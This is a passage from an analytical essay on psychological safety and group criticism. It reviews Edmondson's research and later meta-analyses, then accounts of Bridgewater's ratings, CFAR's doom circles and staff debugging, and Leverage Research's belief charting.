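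The units with the best-rated nurse managers had the most errors. Error rates had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the manager's coaching and rose just as steeply with the quality of relationships in the unit.

Edmondson concluded that her error counts reflected both how many errors people made and how willing they were to reveal them. A unit that made 20 errors and revealed 15 would have a higher count than one that made 40 and revealed eight. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes punitive managers who tended to wear business suits, and more open ones who often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. A nurse in a punitive unit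 said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

Two other results support Edmondson's interpretation. Errors known only because someone volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also showed up in the charts. With only eight units, however, a gap that size could easily be chance. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the better-led units had sicker patients.

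Nobody knows how many errors each unit made. The well-led units may have made fewer than the others, as Edmondson first expected, or just as many. A research group that tracks how many mistakes its members admit has the same problem. If admissions fall after harsh feedback sessions, the members may have become more careful, or they may have learned to keep quiet.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

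Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis wrote in 1965 that individuals need psychological safety to feel secure enough to change. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson applied the idea to whole teams and tested it at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Her definition covers interpersonal risks in general, so it includes asking for help as well as admitting errors and disagreeing.

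She measured a team's safety with seven statements, which members rated from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Three described an unsafe team, where people hold mistakes against you, reject others for being different, or make it hard to ask for help. The other four described a safe one, where members can raise tough problems, take risks, trust that nobody will deliberately undermine them, and feel that the team values their skills. A team could score fairly well by being kind, because only some of the statements concern candour and none covers whether anyone has recently told the leader that he or she was wrong.

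The survey reached 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product development teams. Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe it was, which suggests that psychological safety is a property of the team, not just individual temperament. Members also reported how often their team sought feedback, tested its assumptions and looked for outside information. Edmondson called these activities learning behaviour. For each team, two or three managers who received its work rated its performance.

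Psychologically safer teams reported much more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was still 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning, so it wasn't just due to team members who rated everything highly. Safety also correlated at 0.47 with the managers' ratings of performance.

Edmondson proposed that safety improves performance indirectly, because people who feel safe do more of the things that help a team learn. When she included both safety and learning behaviour in the same analysis, learning behaviour still predicted performance, while the estimate for safety fell from 0.67 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, as her theory predicts. But 51 teams are too few to rule out a direct effect, and because she surveyed them only once, she could not show whether safety or performance came first. For example, a team may feel safe because its customers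 are happy and nobody has a reason to blame anyone.

Her interviews give a better idea of how safety might work. Members of a furniture-staining team recalled that, under an earlier leader, they had responded to complaints about drips from colleagues further down the line by looking for something those colleagues had done wrong. Now they thanked them and fixed the drips. Margie, a long-time member, explained that they no longer thought their critics wanted to put them down. When they were unsure about a part, they sometimes asked people outside the team whether they saw a problem, without mentioning their own concern, which gave them an independent opinion.

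A team that produced brochures was one of the least psychologically safe. One member said its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well", and another complained of getting no honest feedback. Two other publications teams with the same task scored higher on both safety and learning, so the task alone does not explain the difference.

### Why blunt criticism needs safety

Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and constant cheerfulness. She also distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close-knit team may be less willing to challenge one another.

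Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* summarises a 2025 article for managers by Amy Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey. They argue that people in a "nice" team may be withholding honest disagreement. They also argue that psychological safety means members are heard, but doesn't oblige anyone to agree with them, protect their jobs or lower the standard of work. One of their examples is President Kennedy, whose advisers kept quiet about their doubts before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The next year, during the Cuban missile crisis, he used a process designed to make them speak.

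Edmondson and Kerrissey's example from Google is less convincing. Some employees said that the company's 2023 layoffs had violated psychological safety. They reply that an employee who stood up at a staff meeting and criticised the layoffs to senior leaders showed that safety existed. But we can infer little from one brave employee about how many others wanted to speak and decided against it. Edmondson and Kerrissey both disclose that they have done paid consulting for Google.

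Still, the main argument is sound, and it applies to research. Suppose a colleague notices that a researcher's result depends on a coding error. He has to believe that she won't punish him for pointing it out, and she has to believe that admitting it won't ruin her standing. Otherwise he may stay silent, or she may defend a result she knows is wrong. His criticism can be as blunt as he likes, as long as neither of them suffers for being honest.

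A feedback session can protect the critics and still leave the person being criticized unsafe. Requiring everyone to speak can keep the group from mistaking frightened silence for agreement with a plan. But if the group treats the person's mistakes as proof of bad character, she has a reason to hide the next one, and the group may lose her frank account of her own work. This matters most for errors that only she could reveal, such as an experiment she ran and never mentioned.

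### Results across many studies

In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives some of their average correlations between psychological safety and other measures, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
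| Satisfaction | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Safety therefore correlates more strongly with talking and learning than with performance. Its correlation of 0.29 with performance means that safety accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance between groups. A relationship of that size would be useful to a manager if safety causes the better performance, but a team can feel safe and still do poor work.

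The correlation also depended heavily on how researchers measured performance. In studies of individuals, it was 0.40 when someone rated performance and only 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure such as course results. It was 0.54 in published studies of individuals and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured stronger results. Frazier and colleagues did not find the same significant differences among studies of groups, but they had fewer of those studies to compare.

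The size of the benefit also depends on the work. Sanner and Bunderson (2015) combined 51 studies of 3,687 teams, according to Psych Safety's *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*. They used American occupational databases to score how complex each team's work was, how much creativity it required, and how much it involved making sense of unclear information. For work above the median on these measures, psychological safety correlated with learning at 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for work below the median. Its correlations with performance were 0.36 to 0.40 above the median and 0.15 to 0.27 below.

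This is encouraging for research groups, whose work is presumably well above the median on all three. It also means the overall averages are probably too high for ordinary jobs, because most of the teams researchers chose to study did unusually demanding work. Sanner and Bunderson's data fit another explanation equally well, that demanding work makes teams learn and safety helps them respond to its demands. If so, making a team feel safe would achieve little unless its work required it to learn.

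More recent reviews have not changed this picture much. In 2025 Jean-François Harvey and Edmondson reviewed decades of field research. According to Psych Safety's *Team Learning in the Field*, they still regard safety as central to team learning across many settings, but want more research on cultural differences and the role of technology. In *An Umbrella Review of Relational Enablers of Psychological Safety and Identity-Related Gaps* (2026), Gonzalez, Chowdhury and colleagues examined 11 earlier reviews to find out what makes teams feel safe. The factors they identified included inclusive leaders, trust, open communication and emotional intelligence. Only five of the 11 reviews had assessed the quality of their underlying studies, and those five rated the studies "fair" more often than "good". The factors are also only associated with safety, so it remains unclear whether a leader who adopted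 them would make a team safer.

### Problems with the surveys

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking people how safe they feel. Liu, Ein and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (2024), found that all 217 studies they reviewed used self-report questionnaires. People generally answered the items within each questionnaire consistently, with an average consistency score of 0.81 out of 1. This shows that the items measure something in common, but it could be trust in colleagues or job satisfaction rather than psychological safety.

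Only six of the studies reported how closely people's answers matched when researchers asked them again later, and the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.98. About 85 per cent of the studies did not try to validate the questionnaire. Liu and colleagues gave their lowest rating for rigour to Edmondson's scale, which more than half the samples used. That rating depended partly on how later researchers had used the scale, for example whether they had altered it, so it doesn't reflect only the quality of the original seven questions.

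Questionnaires are a particular problem when the same person answers all of them. Someone who likes her job may say that her team is safe, learns a lot and does excellent work. In only 13 per cent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected did the two measures come from different sources, and in 35 per cent they were taken at different times. Correlations were about 27 per cent higher when the same people answered everything at once than when researchers separated both the sources and the times, so this problem inflates the results but doesn't fully account for them.

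Frightened team members may also hide their fear in the survey. If they think the leader punishes honesty, they have a reason to report that they feel safe, especially in a team of eight, where she could guess who wrote what.

Following organisations over time can help establish cause. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* describes a study by Higgins and colleagues (2022) that used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers at 545 New York City public schools over three years. Schools were less likely to meet their federal performance targets where teachers felt safer, and more likely to meet them where teachers felt more accountable. The most successful combination was relatively low safety with high accountability. This surprised Higgins and colleagues, who suggest that without accountability a comfortable school may become a "complaining zone",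 where people talk freely about things that don't improve the teaching.

Even the "low" safety group averaged 2.6 on a four-point scale, so fear did not dominate these schools. Teachers also do most of their work alone, and the targets were based on pupils' test results, which may miss much of what teachers learn. But the idea of a complaining zone fits Brennan's observation about rationalist groups that had no outside goal. A group can be very frank about matters that don't affect whether its research is right.

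### Whether a team can feel too safe

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, argue that very high safety harms routine work. Across five studies, they report that performance improves as safety rises from low to moderate, then declines at high levels unless people feel collectively accountable for results. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli suggests that people may feel extremely safe because they see no consequences for doing badly, or that safety may draw their attention to the few creative parts of a job and away from the routine parts that matter more. As an example of routine work, he says that nobody wants a nurse to try something different when giving medicine.

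Psych Safety, a website that promotes the concept and so has a stake in the dispute, has published a detailed criticism of the paper. In the three studies that report where the decline begins, the starting point is at or above the 97th percentile of safety, where there are very few people or teams to observe. The paper reports no test of whether the decline is larger than chance would produce. If performance rose and then fell, the squared term in the paper's simpler statistical models should be negative, but it is positive for six of the seven outcomes. In November 2026, the website also checked the data archive named in the paper and found no data files.

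The criticism is strong, and the paper doesn't establish that performance falls at very high levels of psychological safety. Its last study, of a retail chain, is the most persuasive because the results came from secret shoppers and sales records. Among stores with little accountability, those with more safety had poorer service and lower productivity. That would be a reason to pair safety with clear standards, which Edmondson also recommends.

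Cappelli's example of a nurse fits his argument poorly. Giving medicine is routine work, but Edmondson found nurses who were afraid to report medication mistakes. A hospital wants its nurses to follow the procedure exactly and to report it immediately when they haven't.

Psychological safety may also cause problems among people who believe that the stakes are very high. Frazier and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pearsall and Ellis, who found that teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook (judging actions by their results) were more likely to cheat when they felt safe with one another. If everyone in a group thinks that a good cause excuses bad acts, feeling safe makes it easier for members to suggest such acts.

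### Criticism and ratings at Bridgewater

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that Ray Dalio founded in 1975, made criticism compulsory. The firm recorded nearly all its meetings and let employees listen to most of the recordings. During meetings, employees used an app called the Dot Collector to score one another from 1 to 10 on dozens of qualities, and everyone could see the scores. Software used the scores to produce a "baseball card" listing each person's strengths and weaknesses. In some decisions, the firm gave more weight to people it considered more reliable on the subject, a practice Dalio called believability weighting.

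Dalio defends the system in his book *Principles* (2017). In 1993 three senior colleagues wrote him a memo saying that he sometimes made employees feel incompetent, humiliated and belittled. He was dismayed, and began working out explicit rules with his staff for how to treat one another. He came to believe that people can't see their own weaknesses, and that painful feedback helps them if they reflect on it. In a 2017 talk he showed a low score that a young researcher had given him in a meeting for how he balanced open-mindedness with assertiveness. He also publicised an email in which an employee gave him a D-minus for turning up to a client meeting unprepared.

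The Harvard psychologists Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey praise Bridgewater in *An Everyone Culture* (2016). They argue that employees elsewhere do a second, unpaid job of hiding their weaknesses and managing other people's impressions of them. They say people at Bridgewater could stop doing this because everyone's weaknesses were visible, and that high rank gave less protection from criticism than usual. Edmondson also used the firm as an example of extreme candour in her 2018 book *The Fearless Organization*.

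The journalist Rob Copeland describes a much harsher place in *The Fund* (2023). He reports that Dalio interrogated a senior employee until she cried, and that the firm then played an edited recording to other staff as a lesson. He also reports that when Dalio did not rank highest for believability, he had the software changed so that he became the standard for measuring everyone else and other people's low scores could no longer lower his rating.

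Dalio called the book sensational and inaccurate. Lawyers for him and the firm denied that one man ruled Bridgewater. Dalio had earlier accused *The Wall Street Journal* of distortion, after Copeland and a colleague wrote about the firm for the paper in 2016.

Both the favorable and the critical accounts of Bridgewater drew on people who had reasons to share their view of the firm. Kegan and Lahey chose Bridgewater because they admired it, studied it with its cooperation, and talked to people who still worked there. Copeland relied heavily on former employees, and those with grievances may have been more willing to talk. By most published estimates, between a quarter and a third of new employees left within about two years, so the employees who stayed and praised the system were partly those who could tolerate it.

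The firm's profits can't show whether this kind of criticism improves reasoning either. Its staff rated one another both in 2008, when its main fund made money while most hedge funds lost it, and in 2020, when the fund lost more than a tenth of its value. A fund's returns also depend on many things besides how colleagues talk to each other.

### What it cost to criticise the founder

Edmondson writes in *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal “Anything Goes”* that difficult conversations should flow upward as well as downward. At Bridgewater they sometimes did, since the D-minus email and the researcher's low score were real criticisms of a billionaire by his employees. But Dalio chose which examples to publicise, and he would have had little reason to include a case that ended badly for the critic.

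Even if every favourable account is accurate, junior analysts risked more from criticism than Dalio did. An analyst who gave him a low score might have embarrassed him briefly but could not get him fired, because he controlled the firm for most of its history. Dalio's low scores could affect an analyst's reputation, pay and prospects, and colleagues could watch the criticism again on the recording. Synanon's residents faced the same inequality as soon as a Game ended.

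Believability weighting widened the gap. There is a good argument for giving more weight to people who have often been right, and a fund can check some of its staff's forecasts against the market, but it can't check their scores for open-mindedness that way. If colleagues assign those scores, and the ratings of high scorers count for more, a few respected people can keep confirming one another's judgment. If Copeland is right about the change to the software, the system protected Dalio from the criticism he said he wanted.

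Bridgewater is one of the few organisations that could measure whether criticising its founder, Ray Dalio, harmed employees, because it recorded meetings and kept the scores they gave him. It could compare the later pay and careers of junior employees who gave Dalio low scores with those of similar employees who gave him high ones. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

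## First-hand accounts of doom circles, circling and debugging at CFAR

CFAR does not seem to have kept recordings or scores like Bridgewater's. Outsiders know about its group criticism mostly from participants and staff who wrote about it, often years later, in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe two very different settings: an optional hour-long exercise at events, and sessions that CFAR employees attended as part of their jobs.

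### The rules of a doom circle

CFAR first ran doom circles in April 2015, at a Boston workshop for people who had already attended one of its courses. Salamon, Smith and Kenzi Ashkie taught the workshop, and its announcement warned that they might push people harder than usual. The name was also meant as a warning, because the organisers thought that gathering people in a circle to say what is wrong with one another is generally a terrible idea, and that saying so openly would reduce the hurt. An events organiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism later wrote down the rules, with help from Ashkie and from Duncan Sabien, who ran CFAR's main workshops for about two years.

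Everyone in the circle has a goal, which may be a specific project or just getting on well in a shared community. When a participant's turn comes, say Steve's, someone reads an opening statement. In Sabien's version of the statement, Steve has asked for help in seeing the truth, and the others speak out of love and respect. What they say may be painful, but "he may take our gifts or leave them, as he sees fit". Each of them then spends 10 to 90 seconds telling Steve why his efforts may fail, and he may answer only "thank you". After a closing statement and a few minutes of silence, the circle moves on to the next person. Anyone who leaves can't come back. People who expect to need comfort can ask for hugs, compliments or quiet, but only after the criticism is over.

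The opening statement allows Steve to disbelieve what he hears, and unlike members of a Chinese study group, he doesn't have to confess. But Sabien's wording also describes the criticisms as "truths", which may make it harder for Steve to treat them as guesses.

The time limits let shy critics say very little and stop confident ones from lecturing. They also keep the exercise short, so six people can all criticise one another in 45 minutes, plus the silences. But 90 seconds is too short to explain a flaw in someone's data, though long enough to say that they seem timid. The limit therefore favours impressions of the person, and if Kluger and DeNisi are right, feedback helps less when it draws attention to the self. One participant thought the exercise should avoid this by having the others imagine that Steve has failed and explain what happened, instead of saying what his problems are.

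Requiring everyone to speak spares critics the awkwardness of volunteering, but Steve can't tell a real warning from a remark someone made only to fill their turn. The critics also hear one another, so the fourth may be repeating the first unless they all write their criticisms down beforehand.

The ban on replying is the most unusual rule. An experienced participant compared it to writing workshops where authors must listen in silence. If Steve could answer, he might feel he had to defend himself or lose face, and his critics might then try to prove him wrong. Under the rule, his silence doesn't count as giving in, and he can consider even an unfair remark without having to argue against it.

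But the rule also leaves mistaken critics uncorrected. A commenter described a feedback round at work that allowed replies. One person told a colleague to do more public speaking, but after discussion, everyone agreed that this was bad advice because the colleague's strengths lay elsewhere. In a doom circle, the colleague would have said "thank you" and everyone present might have gone on thinking the advice was sound.

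The events organiser sometimes went back to a critic afterwards to learn more about a criticism she found apt, and in a couple of cases the critic then helped her fix the problem. But she couldn't remember ever discussing a criticism she thought was wrong. If most people behave this way, critics hear back only about criticisms the recipient agreed with, and will come to think they are better judges than they are.

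The rule against returning presumably stops people who have criticised others from leaving to avoid their own turn and then coming back. It also makes leaving conspicuous and final, so someone who only needs ten minutes alone has a reason to stay. The comfort afterwards is kind, but people have to predict that they will need it. It also ends with the event, while injuries like those in the Stanford encounter groups can last for months.

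Organisers have tried several variations. In one, each critic repeats the criticism to themselves in a mirror, to check whether they are talking about their own faults. In another, critics add something they admire about the target. In a third, the target faces away while the others discuss them for five to ten minutes, which avoids eye contact but makes it even easier for the critics to copy one another. When people hardly know the target, organisers may ask for a gut reaction or a stereotype, on the theory that if one person gets a bad first impression, others probably do too. This is sensible if the target wants to know how they come across to strangers, but it is a poor way to learn whether their project will work.

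### Participants' reports

The participant who made the comparison with writing workshops used to think of himself as thin-skinned, but he remembers doom circles as clearly positive. He found it rare to get criticism he could trust to be both honest and well meant, and he felt closer to the others because everyone took the same risk. During a CFAR mentorship training in 2018, someone he had met only days earlier told him he was too tame and should be more like "a cackling mad wizard". He wasn't sure what this meant, but years later he still found it encouraging that someone thought he had more power than he was using.

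That is a real benefit, but it doesn't depend on the remark being accurate. The events organiser gives better evidence that the criticism was useful. She reports making several changes after her last doom circle, and says feedback from one was part of why she began posting more on a forum that frightened her. But she could judge only whether the changes felt worthwhile, and nobody compared her with similar people who had received written comments or none.

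Another participant recalls the person introducing his circle warning everyone that some criticisms would be wrong. In the introducer's experience, criticisms had a "hit rate" of about 60 per cent when they came from people who knew you well and about 30 per cent when they came from people who didn't. At those rates, someone who hears one criticism each from three friends and two near-strangers should expect between two and three of the five to be right.

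The percentages are one person's impression, not a measurement. A "hit" probably meant a criticism that struck the recipient as true, so a person who rejects painful truths would record too few hits and an insecure person too many. The warning is still valuable because people learn before they start that they should reject much of what they hear. The participant who reported it ignored what near-strangers told him about his work, since they didn't know his field, but he took their first impressions of him seriously. Several of these impressions overlapped and were new to him, and he thinks he gained a lot by working on them.

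He could also sometimes see that a friend had an obviously better career path than the one they were on. Politeness keeps people from saying this kind of thing, but he noticed that people rarely said it in doom circles either. He suggested adding "victory circles", in which people imagine that someone has achieved all their goals in 30 years' time and describe how they did it.

Critics of the exercise worried most about consent. One imagined that anyone who wanted to leave would be told implicitly that they could, but that the people who really care about truth would stay. In a community that admires truth-seeking, refusing to hear criticism can look like a character flaw. Another thought participants would be harsh to seem perceptive, and their targets would pretend not to mind. A third said she would have joined in when she was younger and had less self-esteem, and would have absorbed every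 criticism, even those she thought were probably false.

Defenders answered some of these criticisms. They argued that people who know their own turn is coming have a reason to be kind. One participant said that at events he had attended, people had to leave the default activity to join a doom circle, and organisers made it easy to walk away after hearing the rules. He conceded that this did not remove all the pressure. The organiser who wrote down the rules advised people not to join unless they could accept an experience worse than four out of five others, and warned that people sometimes get hurt.

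The best evidence for the critics' worry came from the discussion itself. One reader had disliked the exercise from the start but spoke up only after others had, because objecting felt like admitting she was bad at truth-seeking. If people hesitate to object on a public forum, where they risk very little, some will surely hesitate in a room full of friends who are waiting to begin. The same hesitation means that the published reports probably overstate how much people like doom circles, since those who enjoyed them could say so freely.

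### Circling and debugging among CFAR's staff

In October 2021, an anonymous former member of CFAR's team wrote that CFAR required its staff to attend circling sessions and that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged by leaders. The account appeared in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher.

Salamon replied point by point, as did Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018. Eli Tyre, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, answered some of the points and said that the account did not reflect his experience at all. One of the claims concerns double crux, a CFAR technique in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it were false.

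| Anonymous claim | Sabien | Salamon or Tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders could refuse debugging, but junior staff could not | Not surprised, though it was more extreme than anything he saw | Salamon: partly true. Tyre: false in his own case |
| Staff had to attend circling and be vulnerable in front of leaders | Close to his experience | Salamon: Sabien's account is probably more accurate than hers would be |
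| Junior staff struggled to protect the privacy and integrity of their minds | Has "the ring of truth" | Salamon: probably true of some and not of most |
| Junior staff who refused double crux seemed dishonest, while leaders could refuse freely | Believable, but no worse than most people's behaviour | Salamon: there were probably such asymmetries |
| Staff felt pressure to defer to Salamon | Did not feel it, but ideas she liked got more attention | Salamon: this happened and was a problem |
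| Staff grew apart from family and friends outside | The opposite of his experience | Salamon: not her experience |
| Leaders cast people as characters in stories in order to blame them | Seems "outright false" | Salamon: mostly or almost entirely false |

Sabien describes how circling at CFAR went from good to bad. At one point the staff trusted one another enough to talk safely about very intimate subjects. Then several new people joined, and without any introduction, everyone was expected to be as open with them as before. Sabien boycotted the circles for several months, until someone told him he had to come back because circling was part of the job. He was one of the more senior people there, and a new employee would have found it harder to stay away.

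Salamon's admissions about debugging are the strongest evidence in the exchange, because they went against her own interest. She could think of at least three people who had a lot of debugging "sort of forced on them", for example in their regular check-in meetings. None of them clearly complained. She called the practice predictably harmful, said she regretted it, and believed it had been more common in CFAR's early years, when the organisation revolved more around her. Tyre says CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff at a time, so three people is a substantial number even if the cases span several years.

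Tyre himself, by contrast, sought out most of his debugging and could end a session whenever he liked. He had deep conversations with Salamon only about once every four months, and he sometimes debugged her. But he recalls that early on he deferred to her too readily and might make big changes in direction at her suggestion without really understanding why. He thinks this did him no great harm and is common among young people who admire someone.

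Salamon explains how she may have produced such deference. She would keep her opinion to herself, listen to how someone saw a problem, and offer evidence that undermined one of their assumptions. Once they revised their view, she would do it again. Eventually they would defer to her, which she says she wanted on some level. The evidence may all have been sound, but the other person never saw why she chose it, so they came to believe her conclusion without being able to check her reasoning. Salamon says she now lets people see what she thinks and why, which makes it easier for them to answer her.

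Counting the people on each side is a poor way to settle the disputed claims. Davis Kingsley, another former employee, thought that the problems were mostly absent or at least weren't the main thing. A former colleague replied that a mostly healthy group can still mistreat a small minority, or even one person, whose complaint is then the easiest to dismiss. People may also behave better in front of those who would object. Sabien thinks this happened with a man elsewhere in the community, who rarely misbehaved in front of him. Sabien added that he had a fairly secure position at CFAR and tends to miss social signals, so he could easily believe that junior staff had felt anxious when he hadn't.

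Loyalty also affected what people wrote. Salamon's first draft emphasised what she thought the anonymous writer had got right. A colleague told her that this was misleading and could unfairly damage other staff's reputations, so she rewrote it to disagree more clearly. The colleague's objection was reasonable, and the final version may well be more accurate, but readers saw it only after two people with a shared interest in CFAR's reputation had discussed it. Sabien, who had left on less friendly terms, said that nobody had asked him to keep quiet, but that he was choosing to hold back many of his opinions.

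Salamon offered to give the email addresses of past and present staff to anyone trustworthy who would survey them anonymously. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. Unlike further comments, a survey would have shown whether three people or most of the staff felt forced into debugging.

### From a workshop to a job

Someone who joins a doom circle at a weekend event hears a few minutes of criticism from people who mostly have no power over her. If she thinks they are wrong, she can say "thank you" and forget about it. That is harder for an employee who circles with her manager, because the manager will remember what she said when deciding what work to give her or whether to keep her. She may also have to circle again the next week.

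The change affects what the group can learn as well as how much people suffer. At a workshop, a participant has little to gain by pretending to agree. At work, an employee may look admirably open if she admits to a weakness and secretive if she stays silent, so her manager can't tell whether an admission is honest or strategic.

CFAR also used circling at AIRCS, a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists that served as a recruitment programme for MIRI. Some people in the circle were hoping to get a job. Salamon now considers this an error, although she also thinks the circling had great benefits. She believes "something pretty powerfully bad" can happen when people explore their private feelings while trying to please an observer who has power over them.

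Salamon says circling aims to make the hidden part of a conversation explicit, so that people can look at it together. When an applicant and a recruiter are both in the room, the most important hidden fact is usually that the applicant wants a job from the recruiter, and saying so aloud doesn't make the applicant any freer to annoy the recruiter.

### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and spent much of her social life around CFAR. She published her essay soon after Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, described her experiences there. Taylor argued that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She compared Curzi's points one at a time with what she remembered.

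Taylor's account of debugging broadly supports the anonymous one. She describes a hierarchy of who could debug whom, in which a senior person could call someone "defensive" but would not accept the same comment in return. She did not work at CFAR, but had heard that discussions of staff conflicts there, which could end with someone leaving, got mixed up with debugging. If so, when an employee disputed her colleagues' version of a conflict, they might have treated her disagreement as a psychological problem to fix. Taylor includes herself among the many people who had theories about how others were broken and how to repair them.

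Taylor also describes pressure over a factual question, how soon human-level AI might arrive. Around 2017, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to think it might be quite soon, and people made considerable efforts to persuade her, because she doubted it. Someone in the community told her that to disagree, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. She later added that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject this way of arguing. The argument included no evidence about AI, and the same person could have made it just as well if the leaders' forecasts had been wrong. AI has since advanced so quickly that those forecasts look much better than they did to many people at the time.

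In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which she says involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She says several other people in or near the same social circle became seriously ill, and she describes fears that she connects with the secrecy and high stakes around her.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, replied that most of these people had been close to a different circle that was hostile to MIRI and CFAR. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his points. Taylor answered that she knew of four people who had gone to hospital, and that three of them, including her, had talked a lot with that circle's central figure. As far as she knew, the fourth had not. Another writer, who thought people were counting his earlier illness as one of the cases, said that the central figure had nothing to do with causing it.

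These accounts are not enough to establish what caused anyone's illness. Drugs, lack of sleep, earlier vulnerability, frightening ideas and conflict with friends may all have contributed, in different combinations for different people. No one knows whether such illness was more common around MIRI and CFAR than among similar people elsewhere. A community that welcomes people who question everything may attract some already at higher risk.

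Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had written that he often spoke of a plan that "we" must carry out to protect the world from AI. Soares said the plan was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added a link to his correction in her essay and thanked him for the way he had written it.

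Another exchange shows how much a short remark can change in memory. Taylor recalled that a CFAR instructor, apparently Sabien, said yes when she asked whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk. Sabien didn't doubt her report but didn't remember the conversation. He supposed that he had casually used Musk's name to mean someone happy, effective, capable and sane. Taylor may have taken a loose comparison as a literal plan, or Sabien may have meant it more seriously in 2016 than he could believe five years later.

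The structure of Taylor's essay also makes similarities easier to find than differences, because she goes down a list of bad things that happened at one organisation and looks for parallels at another. She says that having Curzi's account in front of her helped to prompt her memory, and it probably did. One reader who had talked to many people from Leverage thought its secrecy and paranoia were far worse. According to a colleague, Salamon agreed that debugging by superiors had been roughly ten times less of a problem at CFAR, though that figure is also a guess and favours her organisation.

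Taylor wrote that she wasn't sorry to have gone to MIRI instead of Google or a university, and that she had no reason to think either would have been better for her. She did some of her best research at MIRI, and Soares also praised it.

### Changes at CFAR

By 2021 Salamon had decided to avoid situations where people extensively debug those they have direct power over. She said CFAR had almost none of this by then, because it had reorganised so that nobody had much power over anybody else. If she could start CFAR again, she would first change her habit of withholding information from staff, which she thought she had used, mostly unconsciously, to control people.

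CFAR has also dropped one of its own techniques, internal double crux, in which a person stages a conversation between two conflicting parts of their mind. Salamon had led many people through it on the subject of existential risk, and they often reacted strongly as it sank in that everyone might die. In autumn 2025, after CFAR had resumed its workshops, she wrote that she had successfully campaigned to remove the technique from them. She had come to believe, based on several anecdotes, that it tended to leave people less healthy, especially if they used it often.

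The problem Salamon describes resembles a group winning agreement by pressure, but it happens inside one person. In her account, the part of the mind that is good at abstract argument pretends to listen to the part that wants something other than saving the world, then tricks it into giving way. Encouragement from other people makes this easier. The person feels they have resolved a conflict, but one side has only stopped objecting. Salamon's evidence is anecdotal, and another user of the technique told her it had worked very well for him and for others.

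In the same discussion, a LessWrong writer argued that the rationalist community was too casual about psychosis and that its leaders had not responded properly. Salamon replied that CFAR should not appear to take on more responsibility than it could meet. She wanted CFAR to look after people during and just after its events, and to consider whether the habits it taught would make the wider community healthier or less stable. She did not intend to look after that community herself. She had tried to in CFAR's early years, spending more than 200 hours on cases of psychosis, and had mostly stopped around 2018.

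This plan fits a one-off workshop better than a close community. CFAR can check on a participant the following week, but it may never hear about someone who later tries an exercise with housemates or an employee.

CFAR, which announced another workshop for autumn 2026, still has to decide what kind of relationship it has with the people it teaches. A volunteer who helped test its new material wrote that he couldn't always tell the coaching from therapy, so he didn't know which norms to follow. Therapists' ethical guidelines have long warned against treating people they have some other kind of power over, and Salamon acknowledged in 2021 that CFAR had been slow to see why.

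## First-hand accounts and reporting on Leverage Research

At CFAR, some managers debugged the people who worked under them, which Salamon later regretted. In Leverage Research's psychology programme, the staff's job was to examine colleagues' minds and try to change them. Sessions often involved only one or two colleagues, but many colleagues also lived together, and by late 2018 whole subgroups were deciding what was wrong in a member's mind.

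### Charting and belief reporting

While studying for his doctorate, Anders drafted Connection Theory, which holds that people have basic goals and act to achieve them, given what they believe. According to the theory, a man who avoids parties must have some belief that makes avoiding them seem sensible, and changing that belief should change the habit. In 2012 readers of LessWrong asked Anders what the theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. He replied, in effect, that it made no new general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs gave good predictions about that person. One reader objected that studying someone so closely could improve predictions about them under any theory.

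Researchers made these maps by charting, or drawing boxes and arrows to show how a person's actions, goals and beliefs were connected. According to *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (Anders, 2024), the investigator asked "What is an action you take?" and then kept asking "What is good about that?" until the answers reached a goal that served no further goal. A chart had between 150 and 950 boxes and at first took about 40 hours to make.

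Researchers added belief reporting because people's ordinary answers could mislead. The person resolves to tell the truth, says a sentence aloud, often says its opposite too, and notices what happens. It counts as a sign that she believes the words if they come easily and feel right, and as a sign that she doesn't if she hesitates, shrugs or feels some inner resistance.

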